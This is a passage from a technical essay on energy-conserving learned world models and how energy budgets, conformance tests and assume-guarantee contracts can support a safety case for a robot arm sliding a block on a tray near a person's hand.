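Penalising errors over several steps instead of one during training cut a related model's drift after 2,000 steps from 440% to 190%. A learned energy can be very accurate when the physics is simpler. Wang and colleagues fitted the stiffness of coupled oscillators to noisy force data that included a small component no energy function could produce. The models with an energy function kept the true energy to within 0.1%, while unrestricted models were off by more than 30%. For colliding disks, a symplectic model's energy error rose from 24% with soft contacts to 127% with instantaneous ones. All of these tests used simulated systems.

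Conserving energy also did not help when the physical law changed. Wang and colleagues trained the networks only on attractive gravity and then reversed its sign, so that the bodies repelled each other. The symplectic model stayed stable, but in every test its predictions were closer to the attractive motion than to the repulsive motion. Increasing the training data from 32 to 512 trajectories raised the error from 0.76 to 2.67 times the variance of the true motion, because all the added data showed attraction.

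A different change to the model solved the problem by making the force equal to the gravitational constant times a learned function of the positions, so that reversing the constant's sign also reverses the force. Models with this structure followed the repulsive motion, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18. But the structure has to match the real law. When Wang and colleagues used it for a force that depends on the square of the constant, the model fitted the training conditions almost as well as the correct formula did, but wrongly predicted that the force would reverse with the constant's sign. A test on data like the training data would not have exposed the mistake.

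### An energy-like quantity in a video model

The DreamerV3 models that Bao trained on pendulum videos had no built-in energy. After training, Bao searched for one among polynomials of degree up to four in twelve coordinates of the model's internal state. A good candidate had to stay nearly constant within each recording but differ between recordings. The search did not use the true energy, but the best candidates had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with it.

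This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same search on six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. A network can therefore carry information about energy without having learned any physics. A stronger test used models trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, and the search found no comparable conserved quantity in them.

To correct the drift in the models' own predictions, Bao moved the internal state after each step back towards the surface on which the quantity $C$ had its starting value $C_0$:

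$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\bigl(C(z) - C_0\bigr)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2}$$

At the strongest setting, $\alpha = 0.4$, this lowered the prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5%. Holding a random polynomial constant typically raised the error by 54%, although in one model the best random choice lowered it by 22%. Bao fitted and tested the correction on the same recordings, so the gains may be smaller on new recordings.

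For a verifier, the small size of the gain matters more than its cause. The drift in the energy-like quantity that this correction could remove accounted for only a little of the prediction error. The pendulum also had no motor and made no contact with other objects. With a motor, holding $C$ constant would be wrong, because the energy should change by the work the motor does.

### Port-Hamiltonian world models

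Several world models from 2026 include that work. They use equations in port-Hamiltonian form:

$$\dot z = (J - R)\,\nabla H + G\,u$$

Celledoni and Høiseth used this form, with $J$ in place of $A$ and an extra matrix $R$ that removes energy as friction does. Again, $H$ cannot rise by more than the work done by the input. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, argue that such structure could make predictions more stable and reduce the data needed for training. They also list friction, contact and deformable objects, all common in a kitchen, as unsolved difficulties.

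Most of these models give up the exact energy balance to fit the data better. *HaM-World* (2026) mixes the energy-based motion with the output of an unrestricted network. It ranked first on four of six simulated control tasks and second on the other two. But its learned energy is not an identified mechanical energy, and the paper describes the final model's conservation properties as only a bias. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) added energy-based motion to existing video models and raised task success on one robot benchmark by 2.7%. Its general equation has an extra term for contact and other effects that the energy function doesn't capture. The power of this term can be positive or negative and has no bound, so the term can add energy without limit.

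*PH-Dreamer* (Luan and Shi, 2026) runs a port-Hamiltonian equation alongside the recurrent network that makes the predictions, so even an exact energy balance in that equation would not restrict the predictions used to train the agent. Luan and Shi report up to 7.8% lower energy use and up to 9.4% less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but they state that their physical constraints are not guarantees for the running system.

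The navigation model in *Energy-Structured Latent World Models with Neural Time Fields* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept the energy balance more strictly. The change in its learned energy differed from the net work by less than 0.001 in the model's own units. Its motion predictions 0.8 seconds ahead still had a normalised error of about 0.70 in unfamiliar scenes, so a model can nearly balance energy and work while predicting motion poorly. The complete planner reached its goal in 89.7% of simulated trials, compared with 81.3% for a planner that used only geometry, but 5.8% of its trials involved a collision.

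Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, do have a proof. Their learned energy rises at large distances by construction, so its sublevel sets are bounded. On the boundary of such a set, they compare the rate $d$ at which the model loses energy with the most power $a\,|u|$ that an input of size $|u|$ can add. The state can never leave the set if the input always satisfies

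$$|u| \le \rho, \qquad \rho = \min_{\text{boundary}} \frac{d}{a}$$

For the mechanical energy of a machine with ordinary drag, this limit is zero. Drag of $c$ newtons per metre per second removes energy at the rate $cv^2$, while a push adds it at the rate $|u|\,v$. The permitted push is therefore $cv$, which falls to zero as the machine slows at the end of a swing. A positive limit requires either losses that do not fade in this way or a learned function that differs from the mechanical energy. Such a function may still give a valid proof about the model, but the engineer cannot read its values as joules in the real machine.

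Betteti and colleagues say their guarantee concerns the learned model's states. It extends to a system with model error if someone can bound that error. The input limit then becomes $(d - s)/a$, minimised over the same boundary, where $s$ is the fastest rate at which the error could raise the learned energy. If $s$ exceeds $d$ anywhere on the boundary, the proof fails however small the input limit is.

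### Margins for bounded errors

The same idea works for a hand-written model. Suppose the unmodelled forces on a body never exceed $F_w$, and the body travels a total distance $\ell$ within the horizon. With the highest starting energy $E_0$ and the agent's maximum work $W_{\max}$, the real energy stays below the outer level $E_1$ if

$$E_0 + W_{\max} + F_w\,\ell \le E_1$$

This inequality has no term for integrator error, because a real machine takes no time steps. If the engineer knows the real energy function and these limits, the bound on real energy follows without simulation. The theorem about modified energy is needed only for claims checked by simulation.

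The margin grows with time, so it is useful only for short tasks. A two-kilogram body with at most one joule moves at no more than one metre per second. At that speed, an unmodelled force of 0.1 newtons can add half a joule in five seconds and 2,880 joules in an eight-hour day. Guaranteed dry friction of more than 0.1 newtons would solve the problem, because friction would remove energy at least as fast as the force could add it.

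In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) calculate a margin from data. Their method estimates the energy at each state with an uncertainty range, and a safety filter uses the cautious end of that range. If the estimate at one state is 0.5 joules with a standard deviation of 0.05, the filter uses about 0.62 joules for a 5% risk of error at that state. Covering all states at once requires a wider range. A separate allowance covers errors in the predicted motion. The two risks add up, so with 2.5% for each, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 95%.

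This probability does not decline over the horizon, unlike the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, which falls with every step, because the uncertainty concerns one fixed energy function that is either inside the estimated range or not. The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows how energy flows through the system and where friction acts, and that the true energy belongs to the family of functions considered. It also assumes that each part's energy has only one local minimum, which rules out an object that can rest on either of two shelves. Leung and Paré demonstrated the method on a mass and spring, which meets these conditions.

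*Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) also reports that its controller is guaranteed to bring the true system into a region whose size depends on the model error. As with the other margins, this guarantee is only as reliable as the value supplied for that error.

### Conformance tests

Engineers can get such a number through conformance testing, in which they record the real machine's motions and check whether the model allows all of them. If it does not, they correct the model or widen its error margins until it does.

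The test for an energy bound can be simple. The engineer calculates the machine's energy from measured positions and speeds, then subtracts the starting energy and the work done by the motors. Any positive remainder beyond the measurement error is energy missing from the account. Dividing it by the distance travelled gives an estimate of $F_w$. Speed needs to be measured accurately, because a 1% error in speed causes about a 2% error in kinetic energy.

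A finite number of tests supports only a statistical claim. If 300 independent runs stay within the margin, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar runs would exceed it. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The claim also applies only to similar runs, and retraining the agent can take the machine to states that no test covered.

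The choice of tests can matter more than their number. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had formulas that fitted the data on attractive gravity equally well but gave different predictions for repulsion. Further tests with attraction identified the right formula only half the time, whereas a single test with repulsion always did. An engineer should therefore test under conditions where the predictions of plausible models differ, for instance with the heaviest permitted load or on a wet surface.

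Such testing appears to be uncommon. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that AI agents write for robots and finds that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot. It also warns about automatic judges. On one benchmark of robot failures, the best of thirteen judges based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Measured positions and forces are a safer basis for a conformance test.

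### Limits on the real machine

An engineer can avoid most of the model by limiting energy on the robot itself. Suppose the motors can deliver at most $e_0$, as with an energy tank that never refills. Suppose also that the surroundings are passive, so they return no more energy than they received and had stored. If they store at most $S$ at the start, and the robot starts with $E(0)$, then at every later moment

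$$E \le E(0) + e_0 + S$$

where $E$ is the total energy of the robot and everything it touches. This holds for any friction, stiffness, shape or contact behaviour, even if the simulator gets all of them wrong.

The energy limit is only as accurate as the meter. If a motor produces 10% more torque than the controller commands, a two-joule tank lets through 2.2 joules. The engineer can measure this error on a test bench, which is much easier than measuring every object in a kitchen. The engineer can also meter the electricity, since motors cannot deliver more mechanical energy than they draw. This overestimates the mechanical energy because much of the electricity becomes heat, but the count must include energy stored between the meter and the motors, such as the 11.5 joules in a 10-millifarad capacitor charged to 48 volts.

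Batteries and people are the main exceptions. An engineer can count a battery as stored energy, but including 10 kilojoules in $S$ makes the limit useless. A person can keep adding energy for as long as they push. A separate limit on kinetic energy helps with the robot's own motion, but when someone pushed the arm in Califano and colleagues' test of such a filter, its kinetic energy exceeded the cap.

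The engineer still needs some facts about the world. Turning the limit into a speed requires knowing the smallest mass that could receive the energy, and finding $S$ requires a list of heavy objects on high shelves. These facts are easier to check than full equations of motion.

### What an optimizer can still exploit

A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one whose outcome was predicted too favourably. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 centimetres better than it is. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) describes the same effect in learned models, where optimisation can favour actions with overly optimistic predictions. An energy bound removes only the prediction errors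 that create energy.

A planner can easily exploit an error in the model's friction. Suppose the friction coefficient between a plate and a counter is 0.5 in the model but 0.3 in reality. In the model, a plate released at one metre per second stops after 10 centimetres, so a planner trying to save time might release it exactly that far from the edge. The real plate needs 17 centimetres to stop, so it goes over the edge at about 0.6 metres per second. Its kinetic energy on the counter still never exceeds the value at release, which the model had right.

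If the world model has the wrong geometry, a correct limit on an object's energy can lead to a false conclusion about where the object can go. A 100-gram ball needs 0.049 joules to get over a five-centimetre rail, so a verifier could show that a ball limited to 0.04 joules stays behind it. If the real rail is only three centimetres high, the ball needs just 0.029 joules and can get over it.

The survey also gives a hypothetical example of a sensing error. A robot loses track of an obstacle hidden behind another object, its model predicts a clear path, and a delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop. Neither the tracking error nor the delay changes the robot's energy, but at one metre per second, even a delay of a tenth of a second lets the robot travel another ten centimetres.

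Physical structure may still make a model harder to exploit. In the gravity experiments, the researchers used each model to plan a push and then applied the push in the true simulation. Plans from the structured models worked about as well as predicted. The unstructured model's plans had the smallest predicted error but the largest actual error, although the differences in actual error were within the statistical uncertainty. For *PH-Dreamer*, the average gap between real and predicted reward was 50 points, compared with 60 for the model it builds on. That comparison is less convincing because the gaps are between the best real result and an average of predicted ones.

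Limits on the real machine contain only part of the damage from an exploited error. If the half-kilogram plate slides off a 90-centimetre counter, it lands with at least 4.4 joules, more than twice what a two-joule tank would allow the motors to add. The tank would not register the fall, because the energy comes from gravity, so the engineer has to include that energy in $S$ from the start.

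## Assembling the safety argument for a robot moving objects on a tray

A robot arm controlled by a learned policy slides a flat half-kilogram block from one side of a tray to the other, where a person picks it up. The tray stands one metre above the floor. The person's hand may be on the tray at any time, and the worst place for it is between the block and the rim, where it can't move away.

The claim is that no contact during a whole working day puts more energy into a trapped hand than the hand can tolerate, whatever the policy commands.

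### The harmful energy

With DGUV's values for a clamped hand, 140 newtons and 75 newtons per millimetre, the spring model of soft tissue gives

$$E_{\text{harm}} = \frac{140^2}{2 \times 75{,}000} \approx 0.131\ \text{J}$$

A half-kilogram block with all of this energy would move at 0.72 metres per second.

Both inputs are empirical, and other values are defensible. The limit rises to 0.15 joules with the 150 newtons that Behrens and colleagues proposed for clamping, and falls to 0.105 joules if the hand is 25% stiffer than the standard value. A stiffness error that large is realistic. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, sorts body locations into five stiffness groups and accepts errors of up to 25%.

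The guide also illustrates why a force limit can't be converted to an energy without a stiffness. For brief impacts on the back of the hand, it allows 250 newtons, measured on a device with a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre. At that force, the spring alone would store 0.42 joules. But the device also has a pad in front of the spring, and with the pad stiffness the guide recommends, the two together store about 0.66 joules.

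The 0.131 joule figure also applies only if the contact is blunt. At 140 newtons, the block must touch the hand over at least three quarters of a square centimetre to stay within DGUV's pressure limit for the back of the hand, even if the pressure is uniform. The block therefore needs rounded edges.

### The energy account

The engineer can now write the whole account as one inequality:

$$E_0 + W + \varepsilon_{\text{int}} + \varepsilon_{\text{con}} + \varepsilon_{\text{mod}} \le E_{\text{harm}}$$

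$E_0$ is the energy at the start, $W$ is the work the motors may do, and the three $\varepsilon$ terms allow for errors in the integrator, the contacts and the model. The total covers the arm and the block together, because either could end up with all the energy. The table gives one way to divide the 131 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule).

| Term | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial energy | 0.3 mJ | Arm and block, about 6 kg together, move at no more than 1 cm/s |
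| Work allowed | 90 mJ | An energy tank that refills only at rest |
| Integrator error | 0.7 mJ | About 0.5% of the limit |
| Contact error | 14 mJ | 20 contacts at 0.7 mJ each |
| Model error | 21.8 mJ | A slight tilt of the tray, and motors up to 10% too strong |
| Total | 126.8 mJ | The limit is 130.7 mJ |

The 0.5% comes from leapfrog's error formula for a spring, with a simulated contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a time step of one millisecond. For the half-kilogram block, the time step multiplied by the frequency is 0.14. The same percentage limits the energy a single bounce can add. The controller stops the arm after 20 contacts, so this error can build up over at most 20 contacts.

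Half a degree of tilt across a 30-centimetre tray makes one side 2.6 millimetres higher than the other, which can give the block 12.8 mJ of energy. This amount doesn't grow with time, because it depends only on the difference in height. Motors that are 10% too strong could add another 9 mJ.

The tank refills only when the arm and block are at rest and the motors are off. By then, friction has turned the earlier work into heat, and the block is still at the height of the tray. The energy accounting can then start again, so an energy budget for a short period can support a claim about a whole day.

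The integrator and contact terms apply only to the simulated tray. An engineer who measures the work on the real machine could drop them and give the motors about 13 mJ more. With all the terms included, one budget covers both the simulation and the machine.

### The rim and the fall

The account measures potential energy from the surface of the tray. If the block falls off the edge, it gains 4.9 joules on the way to the floor, about 37 times the limit of 0.131 joules. It gains the first 0.131 joules within 2.7 centimetres. A hand could well be below the edge, since DGUV lists picking up falling parts as a situation designers should expect.

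The speed claim therefore depends on the block staying on the tray. The energy limit keeps it there, because the block would need 0.147 joules to get over a three-centimetre rim.

The first-exit argument removes the circularity that arises because each claim seems to assume the other. The account applies until the block first leaves the tray, and 0.131 joules is too little energy for the block to cross the rim. In the simulation, the engineer must also check that the block can't pass through the rim in a single time step. At 0.72 metres per second, the block moves 0.7 millimetres per step, so a rim a few millimetres thick is enough.

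This calculation works for a block lying on its broadest face, but it can fail badly for a tall object. In *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters* (Heins and Schoellig, 2024), a mobile robot balanced a 1.05-kilogram cardboard box on a tray. The box was 56 centimetres tall with a base 15 centimetres wide. If the centre of mass of such a box is in the middle, 0.10 joules are enough to tip it over, and it releases 2.1 joules as it falls onto its side. An arm that obeyed the energy limit for the flat block could still knock this box onto someone's hand. A low rim might not stop it either, because the box's centre of mass starts well above the rim.

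### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The tank, the tray and the hand each need their own part of the proof. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a way to join such parts. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, and explains that it suits systems too large to check in one piece. For the tray, the pairs of assumptions and guarantees, called contracts, could be:

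- **Energy tank.** If the motors are at most 10% stronger than commanded, they do at most 99 mJ of work between two stops.
- **Tray.** If nothing on it has more than 131 mJ, and every object is flat and weighs at least half a kilogram, everything stays behind the rim.
- **Hand contact.** If the hand is still, the edges are rounded and everything that can reach the hand has at most 131 mJ in total, the force stays below 140 newtons.

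The learned policy needs no contract, because the tank limits the motors whatever the policy commands. An engineer can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the energy proof. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for checking systems with learned parts, gives this as a main reason to verify components separately. If engineers test a system only as a whole, any change to it invalidates all the earlier tests.

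A run can satisfy a contract even when the guarantee fails. In Vin and colleagues' definition, a run satisfies a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, and a false assumption implies anything. If someone drops a screw on the tray, the tray's assumption about weight is false, so the contract holds even if the screw flies over the rim.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that contracts alone are not guarantees. They recommend that a component explicitly report an unknown or degraded state when its assumptions fail. In the tray task, such a report could stop the arm, but only if a sensor can detect the screw.

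### A ten-gram screw

The same 0.131 joules would launch a 10-gram screw at 5.1 metres per second. Launched straight up, it would rise 1.3 metres above the tray, high enough to hit a standing person's face. DGUV states that the eyes must under no circumstances become a point of contact, but a screw can reach them without violating the energy limit.

The screw probably wouldn't receive all that energy in an ordinary collision, but it needs only 3 mJ to cross the three-centimetre rim. If the block hits the screw head-on at 0.72 metres per second and the collision loses no energy to heat, the screw leaves at 1.4 metres per second. It would rise about 10 centimetres if it were then deflected upwards.

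The simulator is also less accurate for the screw. With the same contact stiffness and time step as before, the time step multiplied by the frequency is now 1, and leapfrog's energy error rises from 0.5% to 33%. At the energy limit, that error is 44 mJ, which exceeds the account's remaining margin of less than 4 mJ.

A test could easily miss this error if it used only the 10-gram screw. Working through the leapfrog steps for a bounce off a fixed wall shows that this screw touches the wall for exactly three force calculations and leaves at exactly its original speed, whenever the contact begins. Its energy is wrong only during the contact. But a 9-gram screw can leave with up to 21% more energy than it had, or about 17% less, depending on when the contact begins.

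At 5.1 metres per second, the screw also moves about five millimetres in each step, so it could pass through a thin rim in the simulation. Shortening the step to 0.1 milliseconds would reduce that distance to half a millimetre and the energy error to about 0.25%. This would make the simulation more realistic, but it wouldn't keep the real screw on the tray.

### What the limit costs

An energy budget small enough to be safe for a trapped hand allows very little work. Heins and Schoellig measured a friction coefficient of 0.29 between their boxes and the tray, so sliding the half-kilogram block takes a force of 1.4 newtons. A budget of 90 mJ moves it just over six centimetres. Crossing a 30-centimetre tray takes 0.43 joules, so the arm has to stop and refill its energy tank four times on the way.

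Lifting the block by 20 centimetres takes 0.98 joules, 7.5 times the limit. Refilling the tank during the lift would not help, because the raised block stores the energy and would release it if it fell. So the original account permits sliding but rules out lifting, however slowly and carefully the policy does it.

Robots that carry trays at useful speeds far exceed the energy limit for a trapped hand. In Heins and Schoellig's experiments, the planner did not know how the boxes' contents were packed. Two versions of the planner assumed a particular centre of mass, and both dropped the tall box. They moved it at up to 2.4 metres per second, which gives it about 3 joules of kinetic energy. The version that allowed for many possible positions of the centre of mass succeeded in every run, but its top speed was 1.08 metres per second. Even at that speed, the box alone has 0.61 joules, nearly five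 times the limit.

A robot can regain some of the lost speed if it has better information about the person. Zanella and colleagues compare a robot that must always assume it will hit a trapped face with one that can tell it would only hit a less sensitive body part that is free to move. They calculate that the second robot can move more than ten times as fast. The safety argument then has to show that the robot recognises body parts reliably and detects when one could be trapped.

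### Three repairs

The original design can't lift anything, and it isn't safe with a screw on the tray. An engineer can repair it in several ways, but each repair adds assumptions.

**A kinetic-energy cap.** If a filter limits the energy of motion and not the total work, the arm can lift the block slowly. However, kinetic energy doesn't limit how hard the motors squeeze. Suppose the arm has kinetic energy $K$ when it traps the hand, and the motors keep pushing with force $F_m$ while the tissue compresses by $x$. At the greatest compression, the tissue has absorbed both the kinetic energy and the motors' work:

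$$\tfrac12 kx^2 = K + F_m x$$

For the force $kx$ to stay below $F_{\max}$, the cap has to satisfy

$$K \le E_{\text{harm}}\left(1 - \frac{2F_m}{F_{\max}}\right)$$

If the motors push at 20 newtons, the cap falls from 0.131 to 0.093 joules. At 70 newtons, half the permitted force, it falls to zero, because a constant force applied suddenly compresses a spring twice as far as the same force applied gradually. The original account needs no such correction because it already includes all the work the motors can still do.

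At 0.093 joules, an arm and block with an effective mass of six kilograms could move at 0.18 metres per second and lift the block 20 centimetres in little more than a second, so the lift adds hardly any time. But the engineer must now assume that the pushing force is limited and that the grip never fails, because a dropped block would hit the tray with 0.98 joules. The energy cap also doesn't make the screw safe.

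**Removing light objects.** A rim of height $r$ contains only objects heavier than $E/(gr)$, where $E$ is the energy limit and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. For a three-centimetre rim, this threshold is 444 grams, so a 300-gram cup could get out. A 10-centimetre rim contains objects above 133 grams, and containing a 10-gram screw takes a wall 1.3 metres high. With a low rim, the safety argument depends on nobody leaving small objects on the tray and no chip breaking off the block. A scale under the tray could check the weight at every stop, since a 10-gram screw adds 2% to the weight of the block, but it would not detect a screw that lands while the arm is moving.

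A closed lid keeps the screw on the tray and the person's hand out of it. The energy limit then depends on the strength of the lid, so the arm could move faster and lift the block. The lid needs a latch, because 0.131 joules can raise a one-kilogram lid resting on the rim by 1.3 centimetres, far enough to let a screw out. It also needs gaps smaller than any object on the tray and a switch that cuts the motors when it opens. The person can take the block only when the robot has stopped.

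A robot can also separate motion and contact in time without a lid. Heins and Schoellig (2026), in *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray*, built a robot waiter that drives towards anyone who raises a hand. It stops within a set distance, damps the swinging of its tray, waits a fixed time for the person to take something, and then drives back. The fixed wait is a weak point in a safety argument because a slow person may still have a hand on the tray when it ends. A sensor would have to confirm that the hand has gone.

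For the sliding task, removing light objects is the simplest repair, since it leaves the original account unchanged. If the robot has to lift, the cover requires the least from the grip and the least knowledge of the person, but the robot and the person have to take turns.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes one for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. Besides claims and evidence, that safety case includes warrants, which state what each step of the argument depends on, and defeaters, which can undo a claim. In the tray argument, the spring model of the hand belongs in a warrant and the screw is a defeater.

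The tray claim also holds only under stated constraints. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates such claims from direct assertions of safety. The constraints are the premises of the argument, and Zheng and colleagues name three kinds of support for them: formal guarantees, empirical evidence and enforcement while the system runs. The table lists the premises for the sliding task without a lid.

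| Premise | Rests on | Holds until | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and block start at rest | Measurement | The next refill | Unsafe: the account leaves out energy |
| Motors add at most 99 mJ | Enforcement by the tank, after measuring the torque error | The next refill | Unsafe if the motors are stronger, safe if they are weaker |
| The simulator adds at most 15 mJ | Proof for a simple contact spring, enforced limit of 20 contacts | The next stop | The simulated claim fails, but the real hand gains no energy from the error |
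| The tray is level to half a degree | Measurement | Someone moves the tray | Unsafe: the block gains speed downhill |
| Friction on the tray is about 0.29 | Measurement | The surface changes | Safe: only the number of refills changes |
| The block stays behind the rim | Proof from the energy limit, measured rim height | Any premise of that proof fails | Unsafe: the fall adds 4.9 J |
| There are no light or tall objects | Inspection or weighing | Someone reaches in | Unsafe: a screw can fly out, or a box can topple |
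| The hand is still | Assumption | The person moves | Unsafe: a 0.6 kg hand at 1 m/s brings 0.3 J |
| A trapped hand can take 131 mJ | Tests on volunteers, published injury data | The contact shape or the person changes | Unsafe for sharp edges or sensitive hands |

Each of these premises needs more than a proof to support it. The proof about the rim is sound mechanics, but it depends on measuring the rim and on a working energy tank. The tank is the strongest part of the safety argument because it works even for commands that nobody has tested. The assumption about the hand is the weakest part because neither the tank nor the rim can stop a person from moving.

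Measurements also go out of date. DGUV calls for yearly inspections and for new contact measurements after a program change, which would presumably include retraining the policy. For learned world models, Delgrange proposes treating the match between the model and the environment as a contract that the agent keeps checking. When the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject updates to the policy or ask for more data. For the tray, the engineer could repeat the conformance test of the energy balance at every stop.

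Automatic checks can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed robot episodes involved a success condition missing from the instructions or a test that contradicted them. A program that checks only whether the block is within the tray's outline, seen from above, would pass a block in mid-air.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Vin and colleagues give a rule for combining evidence of different kinds. If one contract holds with probability at least $p_1$ and another with probability at least $p_2$, both hold together with probability at least

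$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

A checked proof counts as probability 1, so it does not lower the total. In an example of an emergency braking system for a car, the control logic has a proof. The brakes are assumed to provide sufficient deceleration with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, on the grounds that separate tests could establish this.

Under the rule, each premise that rests on testing lowers the reliability and confidence the argument can claim. Suppose three premises of the tray argument each pass 300 independent runs, which supports about 99% reliability at 95% confidence for each premise. Together, the three premises then hold in at least 97% of runs, with 86% confidence if the three sets of tests are independent and 85% if the engineer doesn't assume independence.

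For a claim about a working day, each run has to last a working day, so these tests would take 300 days on one machine and still not rule out harm on about one day in 33. Repeating the checks at every stop is far more practical for premises a sensor can check, such as the weight on the tray. The tests also have to use the real tray, because Vin and colleagues' guarantees from testing apply to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

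The RobotCorp case is an argument that a safety case for deploying its coding agent could be made once the developers add certain controls and produce the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. The decision is whether to fund that work. The tray argument justifies a similar conclusion. With the tank, a three-centimetre rim and a scale, it supports a trial in which the robot slides a flat, rounded block while people keep their hands away. It does not yet support people sharing the tray with the robot, since that relies on an unsupported assumption that they will keep their hands still.
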